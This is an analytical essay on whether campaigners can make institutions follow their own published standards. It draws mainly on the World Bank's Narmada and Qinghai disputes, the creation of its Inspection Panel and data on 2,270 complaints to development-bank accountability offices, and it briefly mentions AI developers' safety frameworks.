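# Holding institutions to their own published standards: does civil-society pressure change what they do?

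## How the method works and how to tell whether it worked

During the 1964 presidential campaign, Chicago's city government was not keeping commitments it had made to the Woodlawn Organization, a community group in a Black neighbourhood of the city. The group planned to occupy all the toilets at O'Hare airport and let City Hall learn of the plan. Within forty-eight hours, city officials met the group and promised to keep the commitments. This account comes from *Rules for Radicals* (1971), a handbook by Saul Alinsky, an organiser who worked with the group. Alinsky does not report what the city then delivered.

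The group demanded that the institution keep a promise it had already made. Campaigners use the same method on a larger scale when they press an institution to follow its published standard, which is a rule of conduct that the institution has announced for itself and that outsiders can read. Many of these standards are also self-written, meaning that the institution drafted the text and can change it on its own.

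Alinsky made the method the fourth of his thirteen rules of tactics: "Make the enemy live up to their own book of rules." He reasoned that no organisation, not even a church, can follow its own rules to the letter, so the demand will always embarrass it. He did not necessarily want the rule obeyed. When the school board in Birmingham, Alabama, threatened in 1963 to expel children who skipped school for civil rights demonstrations, Alinsky thought the movement should have sent out more children, so that the board would have to expel them all or back down. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a more literal version, "accountability politics", in which campaigners try to hold powerful actors to policies or principles those actors have already endorsed. These campaigners do want compliance, and they use the gap between what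 the actors say and what they do to get it.

Development banks have faced this kind of pressure for longer than almost any other institution. A development bank is a lender, usually owned by governments, that finances projects such as dams, roads and power plants, mostly in poorer countries. The best known is the World Bank. Its member governments control it through an executive board, where the major financial powers hold the most votes. The banks publish safeguard policies, which are rules for preventing their projects from harming people and the environment. Most also have an accountability mechanism, an office that receives complaints from affected people and checks whether the bank followed those policies. The World Bank set up the first, its Inspection Panel, in 1993 after a scandal over a dam in India. A non-compliance finding is a formal conclusion by such an office that the bank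 broke its own standard.

Companies that build large AI models began publishing standards much later. Since 2023, several have issued safety frameworks, in which they list the model capabilities they consider dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explain what they will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or halt. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish one and follow it.

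### Why an institution might give way

Campaigners normally have to persuade people that a harm is wrong and that a particular institution has a duty to prevent it. When activists attacked Nike in the late 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, for example, Nike had not necessarily broken any law, as Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) point out in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, and the complaint rested on the inequity of making luxury goods with badly paid labour. Campaigners who can cite an institution's own rule do not have to argue either point. The institution can still dispute the facts, argue that the rule does not cover the case, or rewrite the rule, but it cannot easily call the rule unreasonable.

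The next step is to document the gap between what the institution promised and what it did. If a bank has promised that families will have new houses before anyone demolishes the old ones, a few dated photographs may be enough to show that it broke the promise. The tools for this have improved. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes environmental groups that track deforestation and illegal fishing with satellite data and drones, and student teams that help Amnesty International verify video of abuses. Such evidence doesn't help much with a promise to "take due account" of residents' interests, because images can't show whether the bank considered them.

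Campaigners also get facts wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace alleged that the Brent Spar, an installation Shell planned to dispose of in the North Sea, held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figure. A complaint that a neutral office has investigated is therefore more useful than the same complaint in a press release, to the public and to anyone trying to work out later what happened.

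Documenting an institution's failures is not enough if the institution is willing to put up with the embarrassment. Campaigners rarely have direct power over a bank or a company, so the method usually depends on a third party who does. Grant and Keohane distinguish seven ways to hold a powerful body to account, each with its own penalty. Funders can cut its budget. Supervising governments can restrict what it does or remove its head, and courts can impose penalties, including criminal ones. Investors and customers can take their money elsewhere. Bad publicity by itself damages prestige, which matters much more to a consumer brand than to a firm few people have heard of. Employees are also possible allies, since they can object from inside or leave.

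Grant and Keohane divide accountability into three parts: a standard, a judgement on whether the institution met it, and a sanction if it did not. Judgement is easily confused with sanction, because a damning official report looks like a victory. Grant and Keohane argue that openness only provides the information for a judgement, and they do not expect accountability to be effective unless violators are sanctioned fairly consistently. Alinsky drew a similar lesson in Chicago, where the city made commitments under a political threat and stopped honouring them once the threat had gone. He concluded that the pressure that wins a concession has to continue until the institution delivers it.

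At a development bank, one body usually judges complaints and another has the power to impose sanctions, and the people harmed by a project can do neither. An accountability mechanism can find in favour of a group of villagers, but only the board or management can stop the funding. Grant and Keohane see a plain tension between the World Bank answering to poor people and answering to the US Treasury Secretary. They consider such banks more accountable than most firms, but chiefly to powerful states. Villagers with a strong case may therefore still need support from a legislator in a rich country.

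### Decoupling: the case against

A well-established theory in sociology predicts that much of this effort will fail. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and offices because society expects them to. The rules bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. They also tend to interfere with the work, because general rules don't always fit particular tasks and different parts of society expect incompatible things. An organisation can avoid these conflicts by keeping the rules formally in place while letting daily work depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

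Meyer and Rowan also described how organisations manage it. Managers leave goals vague and hand the work to professionals whom they do not closely supervise. Inspection becomes ceremonial. Data that would reveal results go uncollected or unseen. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and tries to ignore how many it cures. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Staff mostly act in good faith and often put real effort into making things work behind the official structure.

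Catherine Weaver applied this kind of reasoning to the World Bank. In *Hypocrisy Trap* (2008), she traces the persistent gaps between the Bank's talk, decisions and actions to conflicting demands on the organisation. In a later restatement, *The hypocrisy of the World Bank* (2024), she calls such hypocrisy often predictable and rational, and sometimes even desired. One of the conflicting demands is to lend. River Resource Hub's *Why the World Bank Continues to Fund Environmental Destruction*, a review of a book by the veteran Bank critic Bruce Rich, describes managers who equate the volume of lending with development and staff under constant pressure to move money quickly. Rich and his reviewer both oppose the Bank, but the review also cites a 1997 internal Bank report, which found that staff knew the lessons of past projects well and generally ignored them when designing new ones.

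Alinsky and the sociologists agree that an institution cannot comfortably disown its own rules. Meyer and Rowan wrote that an organisation sabotages its own legitimacy if it cynically admits that its rules and its work don't match. Alinsky inferred that an institution caught breaking its rules must give ground. The theory of decoupling suggests that the institution has an easier way out. It can apologise, promise reform and perhaps improve the text of the rule, without changing its work. If decoupling is the better guide, pressure should change what institutions say and write far more often than what they do.

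Decoupling may not always be so stable, because it depends on people being willing to overlook gaps between policy and practice, and an investigator with access to the files will not. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a later review of the research, notes growing pressure on organisations to bring practice into line with policy. But a complaints office can itself be merely ceremonial, and we cannot tell from the theory which of these will happen in a given institution.

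### Five levels of change

Pressure can change one thing and leave the rest alone, so it helps to check five things separately: the institution's public reply, the decision that drew the complaint, later decisions, the text of the standard, and the result for the people at risk.

In an invented case, a development bank has a published rule that no family may lose its home to a project before it has a replacement house. The bank lends a government money for a highway, and the contractor demolishes 200 homes before any new houses are built. The residents file a complaint.

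| Level | If the pressure worked | If it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public reply | The bank admits that it broke its rule and gives a date for the new houses | The bank replies that housing is the government's business |
| Decision complained of | The bank stops paying for the highway until the houses stand | The bank goes on paying to schedule |
| Later decisions | On the next highway, staff inspect the houses before they release any money | Staff handle the next highway in the same way |
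| Text of the standard | The bank adds a duty to inspect | The bank changes "before" to "where feasible, before" |
| Result for people at risk | The 200 families live in houses as good as the ones they lost | The families rent rooms on the edge of another town |

The rows can show different results. Suppose the bank stops paying and the government finishes the highway with its own money. The bank has changed its decision, but the families are no better off and may be worse off, because the only party with a rule about housing has left. Or suppose the bank refuses to suspend the loan but presses the government in private, and 150 houses get built. The complaint failed if judged by the bank's formal decision, but most of the families have somewhere to live.

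Later decisions can be hard to interpret even when they clearly change. After one damaging case, a bank may start inspecting houses, or it may stop lending for roads through crowded districts. Stopping the loans spares the next families a demolition financed by this bank, but it does not protect them from another lender, and the district may lose a road it needed. If the bank weakens its standard by adding "where feasible", investigators will find fewer breaches, and its record will improve although its conduct has not.

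Evidence is also easiest to find for the changes that matter least. A public reply appears on a website within weeks, but to learn how the 200 families live, someone has to go back years later and ask them. Complaint statistics commonly record a "commitment", which is a promise by the bank or its client to act on a complaint. It doesn't show that a family has received a house. Alinsky's story about O'Hare airport is evidence of a change in the public reply, but not of any change further down the table.

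### Why cause is hard to show

Suppose all five rows did come out well. It would still be uncertain whether the campaign was responsible.

Success rates are hard to interpret because campaigners choose their cases. Alinsky told organisers to pick targets partly by their vulnerability, and he did so himself. In Chicago, the Woodlawn Organization attacked the school superintendent over segregated schools but not the segregated neighbourhoods that produced them, because changing the housing pattern would have taken fifteen years and more power than the group had. A high success rate among such targets is weak evidence of how the method would work on an institution picked at random. Success rates also leave out complaints that nobody makes. According to Hall and colleagues, 130 countries restrict non-governmental organisations' access to foreign funding, which must prevent some complaints. But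 success rates may sometimes understate how well the method can work, since people often complain only once the bulldozers have arrived and there is little left to save.

Institutions also face several pressures at once. The bank in the invented case may have stopped paying because the residents complained, because the government had missed a loan repayment, or because a legislature in a large member country was threatening the bank's funds. The campaigners may themselves have brought about that last threat. The order of events rules out some explanations, and internal documents can rule out more. Official statements are weak evidence in either direction. When Chicago's officials met the Woodlawn Organization, they claimed not to understand how anyone could have thought the city would break a promise. By Alinsky's account, nobody openly mentioned the airport plan, so a historian relying on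 the city's public statements would have concluded that the threat played no part.

Prevented harm is even harder to detect because it leaves no record. Grant and Keohane observe that accountability always operates after the fact, but that the expectation of a penalty can deter those in power beforehand. If a bank official remembers the highway and quietly drops a plan to run a railway through the next town, there will be no complaint, finding or file. A small number of complaints could therefore mean that the standard is working well or that people have given up on it.

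Comparisons across many institutions deal with some of these problems. Ranjit Lall (2025), in *Making Global Governance Accountable*, tracked 52 international institutions from 1960 to 2018 and scored each one every year on whether it had mechanisms such as a complaints procedure, an evaluation office and a policy on public access to information. Institutions adopted stronger mechanisms when more international non-governmental organisations were active in their field. Lall controlled for fixed differences between institutions and for events that affected all of them in the same year. The relationship also held when he tested whether open institutions were attracting campaigners, rather than campaigners making institutions more open. Groups headquartered in the five most powerful member states accounted for about half of the relationship, which fits the idea that pressure works through whoever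 can impose a sanction.

This is good evidence that organised pressure helps to create rules and the offices that police them. In the table above, it falls closest to the text of the standard, where someone who believes in decoupling would also expect change. To find out whether pressure changes conduct, researchers have to compare projects or factories that came under pressure with similar ones that did not, or follow a single complaint closely enough to see who made each decision and when.

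## Narmada and Qinghai: the World Bank withdrew and the borrower went on

In 1985 the World Bank approved a $450 million loan for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river in western India, the first large dam of a planned series. Its supporters promised irrigation, electricity and drinking water for the dry state of Gujarat. The reservoir would flood villages there and in neighbouring Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh, and many of the people it would displace belonged to tribal communities.

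The Bank's 1980 resettlement policy already called for displaced people to end up at least as well off as before. The policy grew out of a disaster at Sobradinho in Brazil, where the Bank had financed a dam with no plan for the people in the valley, and soldiers evicted them as the water rose. Fox and Brown (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of NGO Advocacy Campaigns on World Bank Projects*, write that this episode and a more successful protest against dams on the Chico river in the Philippines encouraged the Bank to listen to its own social scientists, who had been asking for a policy.

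Five years later, the Bank did not apply its resettlement policy to Sardar Sarovar. According to *An Overview of Revisions to the World Bank Resettlement Policy*, the Bank made the loan before the Indian government had finished its own environmental review, and the project broke the Bank's requirements on resettlement, indigenous peoples and environmental assessment.

Nobody had properly counted the people who would have to move. The Bank assumed about 33,000 when it approved the project, according to a later article in HuffPost. The World Bank's official history of its Inspection Panel gives more than 120,000, and critics later put the figure above 300,000. Part of the gap probably comes from the canals. A 1992 Bank document mentioned 24,000 families, or at least 120,000 people, who would lose a sizeable part of their land to the canals. The Bank had never appraised how the canals would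 affect them.

### The campaign and the Morse review

Opponents in the valley organised as the Narmada Bachao Andolan, or Save the Narmada Movement. In September 1989 Indian activists burned an effigy of the agreement between their government and the Bank. Human Rights Watch (1992) described the state governments' response as an increasingly repressive campaign to stop opponents from organising in the affected villages. Foreign groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund in the United States, took the case to the countries that fund the Bank.

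The pressure led the Bank's president, Barber Conable, to order the Bank's first independent review in 1991. He appointed Bradford Morse, a former head of the United Nations Development Programme, to lead it, with Thomas Berger as deputy. They reported in June 1992. According to an internal World Bank memo, *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), Morse told reporters that the project had gone ahead without the data needed to judge what people would need or how much environmental damage it would do, and that nobody had consulted the people affected. He recommended that construction stop and that the Bank "step back" until the studies were done.

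The review also criticised the Bank for not following its own resettlement policies of 1980 and 1982, as the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported in *There are no new insights in the Morse committee's recommendations*, and it doubted that Gujarat could resettle everyone who would have to come from the other two states. *Wanted*, an opinion article in the same magazine, went further and argued that the Bank should withdraw because the project could never meet its standards. Campaigners who took this view saw the resettlement policy as a reason to stop the loan, and a better resettlement plan would not have satisfied them.

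In August, the Government of Gujarat's *No Cancelling Tomorrow* (1992) dismissed the findings as misperception and conjecture that would condemn the hopes of millions of potential beneficiaries. The World Bank's managers endorsed most of the findings, according to a summary published by IELRC, an environmental law research centre, but did not accept the recommendation to step back. In September they sent the Bank's board of executive directors a paper proposing next steps.

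Morse and Berger had returned to private life by then, but when they saw the managers' paper they wrote to the Bank's new president, Lewis Preston, with copies to the directors. Their letter (Independent Review, 1992) is unusually good evidence of how an institution can accept criticism and neutralise it at the same time. Their central finding had been that the Bank's "incremental strategy", under which building continued while the Bank asked for gradual improvements, had itself undermined resettlement. The managers left that finding out and proposed more of the same strategy. They presented one hectare of land for each landless family as progress, although an Indian tribunal had set a minimum of two in 1979. They promised an environmental work plan for January 1993, a plan that the loan terms had required by the end of 1985. They also assured the directors that Bank staff had discussed the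 river-flow data "at length" with the review's specialist. Morse and Berger replied that these discussions consisted of a few telephone calls, and that the Bank's caller had not at first read the specialist's report.

The directors nevertheless decided to keep funding the dam and to review India's progress again in April 1993, as Down To Earth reported in *World Bank to continue aid*. Opponents had already bought full-page advertisements in the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. After the decision, hundreds of citizens' groups threatened to lobby harder, according to *Cracks in the Dam* (McCully, 1992).

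In March 1993, before the April review, India gave up what remained of the loan. Wade (2011), in *Muddy waters*, describes this as the first time the Bank had ended an agreement over the environment and the treatment of displaced people, after nearly a decade of fighting inside and outside the Bank. Fox and Brown write that the cancellation was only "nominally" India's, but because India formally made it, the board did not have to rule on whether its own conditions had been met.

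Construction continued without the Bank. Fox and Brown think the loss of foreign support strengthened the dam's opponents in India. By 1995 money problems and a Supreme Court case had largely halted the work, but the court let it resume in 2000. Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the finished dam in 2017. By HuffPost's count, the project had forced 350,000 people from their homes, more than ten times as many as the Bank originally assumed. River Resource Hub's *New Independent Review Documents Failure of Narmada River Dam*, which comes from the dam's opponents, cites a later study that found that the promised benefits had not materialised and the costs were higher than expected.

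### How a threat to the Bank's funds produced the Inspection Panel

The campaign had more effect in Washington than in the Narmada valley. The Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association (IDA), depends on governments to refill it every few years, and the United States was the largest donor. When a refill was due in 1993, the congressional subcommittee that dealt with the American share, chaired by Representative Barney Frank, held hearings where people from places harmed by Bank projects testified. The subcommittee then threatened to withhold the money unless the Bank made reforms, including creating an office to hear complaints.

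Internal criticism had already made the Bank harder to defend. A task force led by Willi Wapenhans, one of the Bank's vice presidents, had just described an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for pushing through as many projects as possible. Eveline Herfkens, the Dutch executive director at the time, later said that after Narmada "there was no way to avoid the Inspection Panel".

The Panel's strength was still open to debate. Environmental groups wanted an independent appeals commission. Four executive directors proposed an in-house inspection unit, which Bank staff wanted to make temporary. Directors worried about receiving too many complaints, so the final text required at least two complainants, all from the borrowing country. One director had the word "independent" struck from the Panel's formal title. The board approved the final text on 22 September 1993.

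*The Qinghai Project* (2000), the Inspection Panel's report on its best-known early case, sets out the procedure as it then stood:

1. Two or more people who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed them, or could, send the Panel a request for inspection. They have to claim that the harm comes from the Bank's failure to follow its own policies.
2. The Panel checks that nothing bars it from hearing the case and registers the request. Bank management then has 21 working days to reply.
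3. The Panel takes another 21 working days to decide whether the complainants and their complaint are eligible, and recommends for or against an investigation. The board decides whether one takes place.
4. If the board agrees, the Panel's three members investigate without a deadline.
5. The Panel sends its findings to the board and to management, which has six weeks to recommend what the Bank should do about them.
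6. The board takes the final decision. Three days later the Bank publishes the findings and management's recommendations.

The Panel can judge only the Bank, not the borrowing government, even if that government's police or contractors did the damage, and it cannot order a remedy. The complainants also did not receive the findings until the board had acted on them.

Management soon made the third step less dangerous by offering the board a plan to fix the problems before the vote on an investigation. Directors from borrowing countries, who disliked investigations, could then say there was nothing left to investigate. Only two of the first 15 requests led to an investigation, and the board turned down the Panel's recommendation four times. In 1999 the board tightened the procedure so that the early stage dealt only with eligibility. Over the next decade it approved all 20 investigations the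 Panel recommended.

### Resettlement beyond the one dam

In 1992, at the height of the Narmada dispute, the Bank began a review of every project in its portfolio between 1986 and 1993 that forced people to move. The review is better evidence of the Bank's practice than the Sardar Sarovar case alone, because nobody picked the projects for being scandalous. The reviewers worked inside the Bank but did not depend on project managers' accounts. They also did their own fieldwork and talked to non-governmental organisations.

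Jonathan Fox used the review to study when a reformed policy changes what staff do. He noted that the Bank viewed the results favourably while its critics did not, and the findings, as Fox and his co-editor David Brown summarise them, support both readings. The review covered 192 projects that displaced about 2.5 million people. Projects often failed to restore the incomes and living standards of those they moved, which had been the policy's main requirement since 1980. The reviewers put most of the blame on governments, especially those of India and Indonesia, but they also listed steps that the Bank's own staff had skipped. For example, some projects had no resettlement plan, or no record of how people had lived beforehand, so nobody could tell whether they had become poorer.

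The reviewers saw some improvement from 1991 but warned that part of it might be superficial, since Bank staff appraising a project tended to overestimate how well resettlement would go. Morse reported in June 1992, so his report cannot have started the improvement, although the protests of the preceding years or a 1990 revision of the resettlement policy may have. Fox (1998), in *When Does Reform Policy Influence Practice?*, used a review that ended in 1993, too early to cover most projects designed after the scandal. A project can take a decade from design to completion, so for years after a reform, villagers live with decisions that staff made before it. Fox and Brown call this the pipeline effect.

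### The settlers of Qinghai

By 1999, when the next major dispute began, the Bank had a revised policy, the results of the review and a working Inspection Panel. The dispute concerned its plan to finance the move of 57,775 poor farmers within the Chinese province of Qinghai. The farmers lived in eroded highland villages in the east of the province and were to move voluntarily to newly irrigated land about 450 kilometres to the west, in a prefecture that China had designated as Tibetan and Mongolian. The plan included a 40-metre dam, some 85 kilometres of canals, two new towns and a number of villages, and it would more than double the population of the receiving county. It accounted for $40 million of a $160 million anti-poverty project that covered three provinces and, by the Bank's estimate, 1.7 million people.

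The move would also displace people who had not volunteered. About 4,000 herders and farmers were already using the land.

In April 1999 the Tibet Information Network reported on the plan. On 18 June the International Campaign for Tibet, an American organisation, filed a request for inspection listing the Bank policies it believed the project had broken. The Dalai Lama and the actor Richard Gere were among those who spoke out against the settlement. On 24 June the board approved the loan but froze the Qinghai money until it had dealt with the complaint. *World Bank approves China Western Poverty Reduction Project* (1999), Probe International's reprint of the Bank's announcement, called this an unusual step.

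Management replied in July that the project complied with every relevant policy except the one on disclosing information. China objected that the complainants were foreigners and did not live in the area. The rules allowed outsiders to represent local people only in exceptional circumstances, and the campaigners argued that Tibetans in Qinghai could not safely complain for themselves. The board avoided ruling on the objection by ordering the investigation in its own name, which it had never done before.

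The Panel delivered its report in April 2000. It cleared the project on dam safety and three other points, but found apparent violations of six policies, including those on environmental assessment, indigenous peoples, resettlement and disclosure. Much of this followed from Bank staff's early decision to put the project in Category B instead of Category A, which is for the riskiest projects and requires a full environmental assessment. Category B requires much less. Staff made the decision before any of those responsible had visited the land where the settlers would go. The first to visit, a consultant, recommended Category A. Senior staff talked him out of it, or at least overruled him, although the Bank's own list of typical Category A projects included dams, irrigation and resettlement. One senior official told the Panel that the Bank's environmental specialists hesitated to take a hard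 line because project budgets paid part of their salaries.

The Panel also checked whom the project's planners had consulted. The planners surveyed all 63 households that held formal leases on the land and about a third of the 248 households that farmed an existing irrigated area. They surveyed none of the largest group, the 289 herding households (2,411 people) who drove their animals across the site twice a year. In the whole area receiving settlers, they spoke to three Tibetan households. Respondents had to put their names on the questionnaires. During its visit, the Panel found what it called a climate of fear, although it also heard many people speak well of the project.

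The Panel found Bank staff deeply divided over whether the policies were binding. Some regarded them as ideals to strive for. Others, of equal or higher rank, said that compliance would then be impossible to measure. Management had defended the Category B decision partly by pointing to similar projects in China over the previous ten years, and several staff told the Panel that in China "things are done differently". The Panel found nothing in the policies that allowed a country's political system, or the Bank's past practice there, to determine what the policies required. It accepted that staff had some flexibility, but not enough to override clearly mandatory provisions.

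Eight years after the Morse review, and with a complaints office in place to enforce the rules, people at every level of the Bank still disagreed about whether the rules were binding. This is the report's most troubling finding for anyone who thinks that Narmada had reformed the Bank, and it fits the theory of decoupling. Stricter wording would have been of limited help, since the policy already listed dams and resettlement under Category A.

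Normally, the public would have seen the report only after the board's decision, but an opponent of the project gave The New York Times a copy beforehand. Sixty members of the US Congress signed a letter calling for its release before the vote, according to Probe International (2000). *China project shakes Bank* (Bretton Woods Project, 2000) reported that the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, continued to back the project, while the American, Japanese and Dutch governments opposed the loan. The American director, Jan Piercy, argued that the Bank had to keep its own commitments. Canada's director made a similar case in the *Statement read by Terrie O'Leary, World Bank Executive Director for Canada* (2000), saying that the board had created the Panel so that the Bank would live up to its stated intentions.

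Management offered a compromise in which the Bank would keep the money frozen until experts had finished further social and environmental studies. The changes would cost a little over $2 million. After nearly seven hours of talks in July 2000, China withdrew its request for the Qinghai money and decided to pay for the settlement itself. An account carried by Global Policy Forum attributes the decision to the Chinese premier, Zhu Rongji. The rest of the project went ahead with Bank money in the other two provinces.

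### What changed at each level

| Level | Sardar Sarovar | Qinghai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public reply | Management endorsed most of the Morse findings, then gave the board a misleading account of them | Management denied all breaches but one; after the Panel's report it conceded failings in consultation, environmental analysis and disclosure |
| Decision complained of | The board voted to continue; India gave up the rest of the loan five months later | The Bank paid out nothing for the settlement, and China withdrew |
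| Later decisions | The Bank reviewed all its resettlement projects and prepared fewer large dams | Wolfensohn strengthened the Bank's environment department |
| Text of the standard | The board created the Inspection Panel | No clear change; the Panel insisted that the existing text was binding |
| Result for people at risk | India finished the dam, and displacement far exceeded the Bank's estimate | China took over the plan; the herders could no longer turn to the Panel |

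The board itself cancelled nothing in either case, although the two entries for "decision complained of" look like victories. Both borrowers gave up the Bank's money when it had become more trouble than it was worth. The bottom row is also less certain for Qinghai than for the Narmada. Once China was paying for the project, the Panel had no standing to go back, and it is much harder to establish what became of the settlers and the herders.

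Other campaigns show the same pattern. Fox and Brown compiled a list of 36 campaigns against Bank projects that had some effect, a third of them about dams. They concluded that protest often influenced the Bank's later policies but had limited impact on the projects that had provoked it. Their list leaves out campaigns that achieved nothing, so if anything it overstates how effective protest is.

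### Did the campaigns only move the harm?

A critic of both campaigns can argue that they removed the one party that had a resettlement policy and a complaints office, leaving the villagers with a government that had neither. On this view, the campaigners won and the Bank protected its reputation, but both results harmed the people in the valley.

The argument depends on how much protection the Bank was giving, which at Sardar Sarovar was not much. The Bank had supervised the project for seven years without obtaining the environmental work plan that its own loan required, and when reviewers pointed this out, management proposed to continue as before. The displaced families might have done somewhat better if the Bank had stayed and had to answer to its board every few months, but the record up to 1992 gives little reason to expect it.

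The critic's case is stronger in Qinghai. Construction with Bank money had not begun, the Panel had identified which households nobody had consulted, and management was offering to pay for the missing studies. If the Bank had stayed on those terms, someone would probably have had to ask the 289 herding families what they wanted. They might not have been able to answer honestly, though, because people there were afraid to criticise the project. The International Campaign for Tibet was also acting for people who feared the settlement itself. It was not asking for a better survey, and the end of foreign funding had some value for the people it represented. According to the account carried by Global Policy Forum, the decision was likely to discourage other international organisations from paying to move non-Tibetans into Tibetan areas.

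The 57,775 farmers who were supposed to gain from the move had no comparable voice in Washington. Pallas (2010), in *Does Civil Society Really Democratize Global Governance?*, studied the fight over the IDA money and concluded that such campaigns made the Bank more open and accountable but gave most of the new influence to organisations in rich countries. Those organisations worked through the Bank's largest donors, and governments in poorer countries lost influence as a result. A campaign's victory therefore may not reflect what everyone affected wanted, though the finding does not show that the campaigners were wrong about either project.

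India and China could also afford to go on alone, but Nepal could not. In the Panel's first case, villagers complained about Arun III, a dam that would have cost about $1 billion in one of the world's poorest countries. Wolfensohn withdrew the Bank's support in 1995, which stopped the project at the time. What a bank can achieve by withdrawing depends in large part on whether the borrower can find the money elsewhere, and later cases show that this is a general problem.

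Complainants do not always want the Bank to leave. In 1996 some 3,000 farmers in Bangladesh petitioned the Panel. They worked islands in the Jamuna river that surfaced only in the dry season, and a Bank-financed bridge threatened to wash them away. The planners had surveyed the river in the rainy season and missed the islands. The farmers wanted compensation and did not oppose the bridge. While preparing its reply, management worked out a compensation scheme with the government, so the board never had to order an investigation. When the Panel visited in 1998, it found the scheme working, with minor difficulties. The evidence comes from the Bank's own account, but the complaint seems to have reached the bottom row of the table, which neither the Narmada nor the Qinghai campaign did.

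Defenders of the two campaigns can answer that they changed the Bank for everyone who came later, and should be judged on that rather than on the harm at one dam or settlement. Some of that is well supported. Without the Narmada campaign there would probably have been no Panel in 1993, and the Jamuna farmers would have had nowhere to send their petitions. By the mid-1990s the Bank was preparing fewer large dams than it had funded a decade earlier, except in China, where independent campaigners could not operate. Ebrahim (2009), in *The World Bank's Disclosure Policy Review*, told the US Congress that the share of environmental assessments with public consultation had risen from about half in 1992 to 87 per cent in 2001. But he reported that consultation was often arbitrary and late, and that the incentives of Bank staff had changed very little.

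The Narmada dispute began over the Bank's resettlement rule, and the later evidence on resettlement is poor. In 2010 the Bank's evaluators faulted management for failing to keep basic statistics on how many people the Bank's projects displaced. Michael Cernea, while a senior social scientist at the Bank, had credited outside critics with making it more aware of displaced people. In 2014 he and a colleague complained that management had still taken no interest in collecting the figures. Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank admits serious flaws in resettlement policy* (2015) describes the review that followed as the first comprehensive one in 20 years. The review had to estimate the number of people displaced because the Bank lacked accurate data.

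## What came of 2,270 complaints against development banks

Narmada and Qinghai were unusual cases. Most people who complain to a development bank don't have the support of celebrities or members of the US Congress. By the end of 2022, people had filed at least 2,270 complaints with 16 accountability mechanisms. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) is the most complete attempt so far to find out what those complaints achieved.

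About 15 per cent of the closed complaints had led to a commitment, meaning a recorded promise to act, and about 10 per cent had led to a completed one. Among eligible complaints, those that met the office's conditions for taking a case, 46 per cent led to a commitment and 31 per cent to a completed one.

Accountability Counsel is a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that advises and represents people who bring these complaints, so it has an interest in showing that complaints offices deliver too little and that complainants do better with outside help. However, its data come mostly from agreements, action plans and monitoring reports published by the banks and complaints offices. According to *Are Complaints Delivering Remedy?* (Araabi, 2023), the NGO's staff and students from a human rights clinic at Yale Law School read these documents and recorded each promise and, where they could,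 whether anyone had kept it. If the documents overstate what the banks did, the true rates of kept promises are lower than the recorded ones. The researchers also held 45 interviews with people involved in 25 of the complaints.

### From filing to remedy

A complaint that an office accepts can go to compliance review or dispute resolution. In a compliance review, investigators check whether the bank followed its own policies. In dispute resolution, a mediator helps the complainants reach an agreement with the company or government behind the project, and nobody rules on whether the bank broke its policies. Accountability Counsel's *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?*, which summarises an earlier version of the data, gives the number of complaints left at each stage.

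| Stage | Complaints left | Share of closed complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 1,897 | 100% |
| Found eligible | 710 | 37% |
| Investigation report or mediated agreement | 495 | 26% |
| At least one commitment | 260 | 14% |
| Remedial action taken | 155 | 8% |

Most complaints fail early. Accountability Counsel's *Charting the path of every single complaint* (2024) examined 1,644 closed complaints. The offices had closed 700 almost as soon as they arrived, another 329 after registering them and 125 after assessing their eligibility. Common reasons were that the complaint fell outside the office's mandate, that the complainants had not first tried to settle the matter elsewhere, or that the bank's funding had ended. In many cases, particularly before 2020, the office gave no public reason. Some of these closures must have been right, since no office can hear every grievance about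 a bank. Closures because funding had ended are harder to defend because they let a bank escape scrutiny by leaving the project.

Complaints that get past this stage usually end in a non-compliance finding or an agreement. Of the 282 that reached a compliance review, 188 found that the bank had not complied and 61 found that it had. The result of the other 33 is unclear from the public record. Of the 175 that reached dispute resolution, 121 produced an agreement.

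Many complainants win without getting a recorded commitment, but part of this gap is due to missing public records. The European Investment Bank's complaints office receives the second-most complaints of these offices, but the public can rarely see how the bank responds to its findings, so Accountability Counsel left the office out of most of the 2025 analysis. Among the remaining offices, more than 80 per cent of complaints that completed an investigation or mediation led to at least one commitment.

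Some of the 2025 study's figures are inconsistent. The summary gives the share of closed complaints with a commitment as 15 per cent, but the counts elsewhere are 255 of 1,796 (14 per cent) and 280 of 2,147 (13 per cent). That difference hardly matters, but the one for eligible complaints is larger. The summary gives the share with a completed commitment as 31 per cent, while the main text gives 193 of 448, or 43 per cent, and includes complaints that an office later merged and treated as one. The lower figure fits the rest of the study better. Among all closed complaints, 174 of the 255 with a commitment had a completed one, which is about two-thirds. Applying that ratio to the 46 per cent of eligible complaints with a commitment gives about 31 per cent.

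There is little sign that the rates have improved. *Glass Half Full?* (2016), which Accountability Counsel wrote with ten other organisations, followed 684 concluded complaints. Of these, 8 per cent ended in a settlement and 7 per cent led the bank's management to produce an action plan. Commitments normally appear in one of these two documents, so the share of complaints that led to commitments was already about 15 per cent. The comparison is rough because the later study covers more institutions and its data include the older complaints.

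### What a completed commitment can mean

Accountability Counsel defines a commitment as an explicit promise, by the bank or its client, to take corrective, remedial or preventive action. The definition covers a promise to pay a displaced family, and it also covers a promise to write a guidance note for bank staff. The researchers found 1,758 commitments and evidence that someone had completed 900 of them. The rates for some of the main categories were:

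| What the bank or client promised | Commitments | Completed | Completion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to procedures, guidance, training or policy | 331 | 203 | 61% |
| Consultation, disclosure and social studies | 318 | 159 | 50% |
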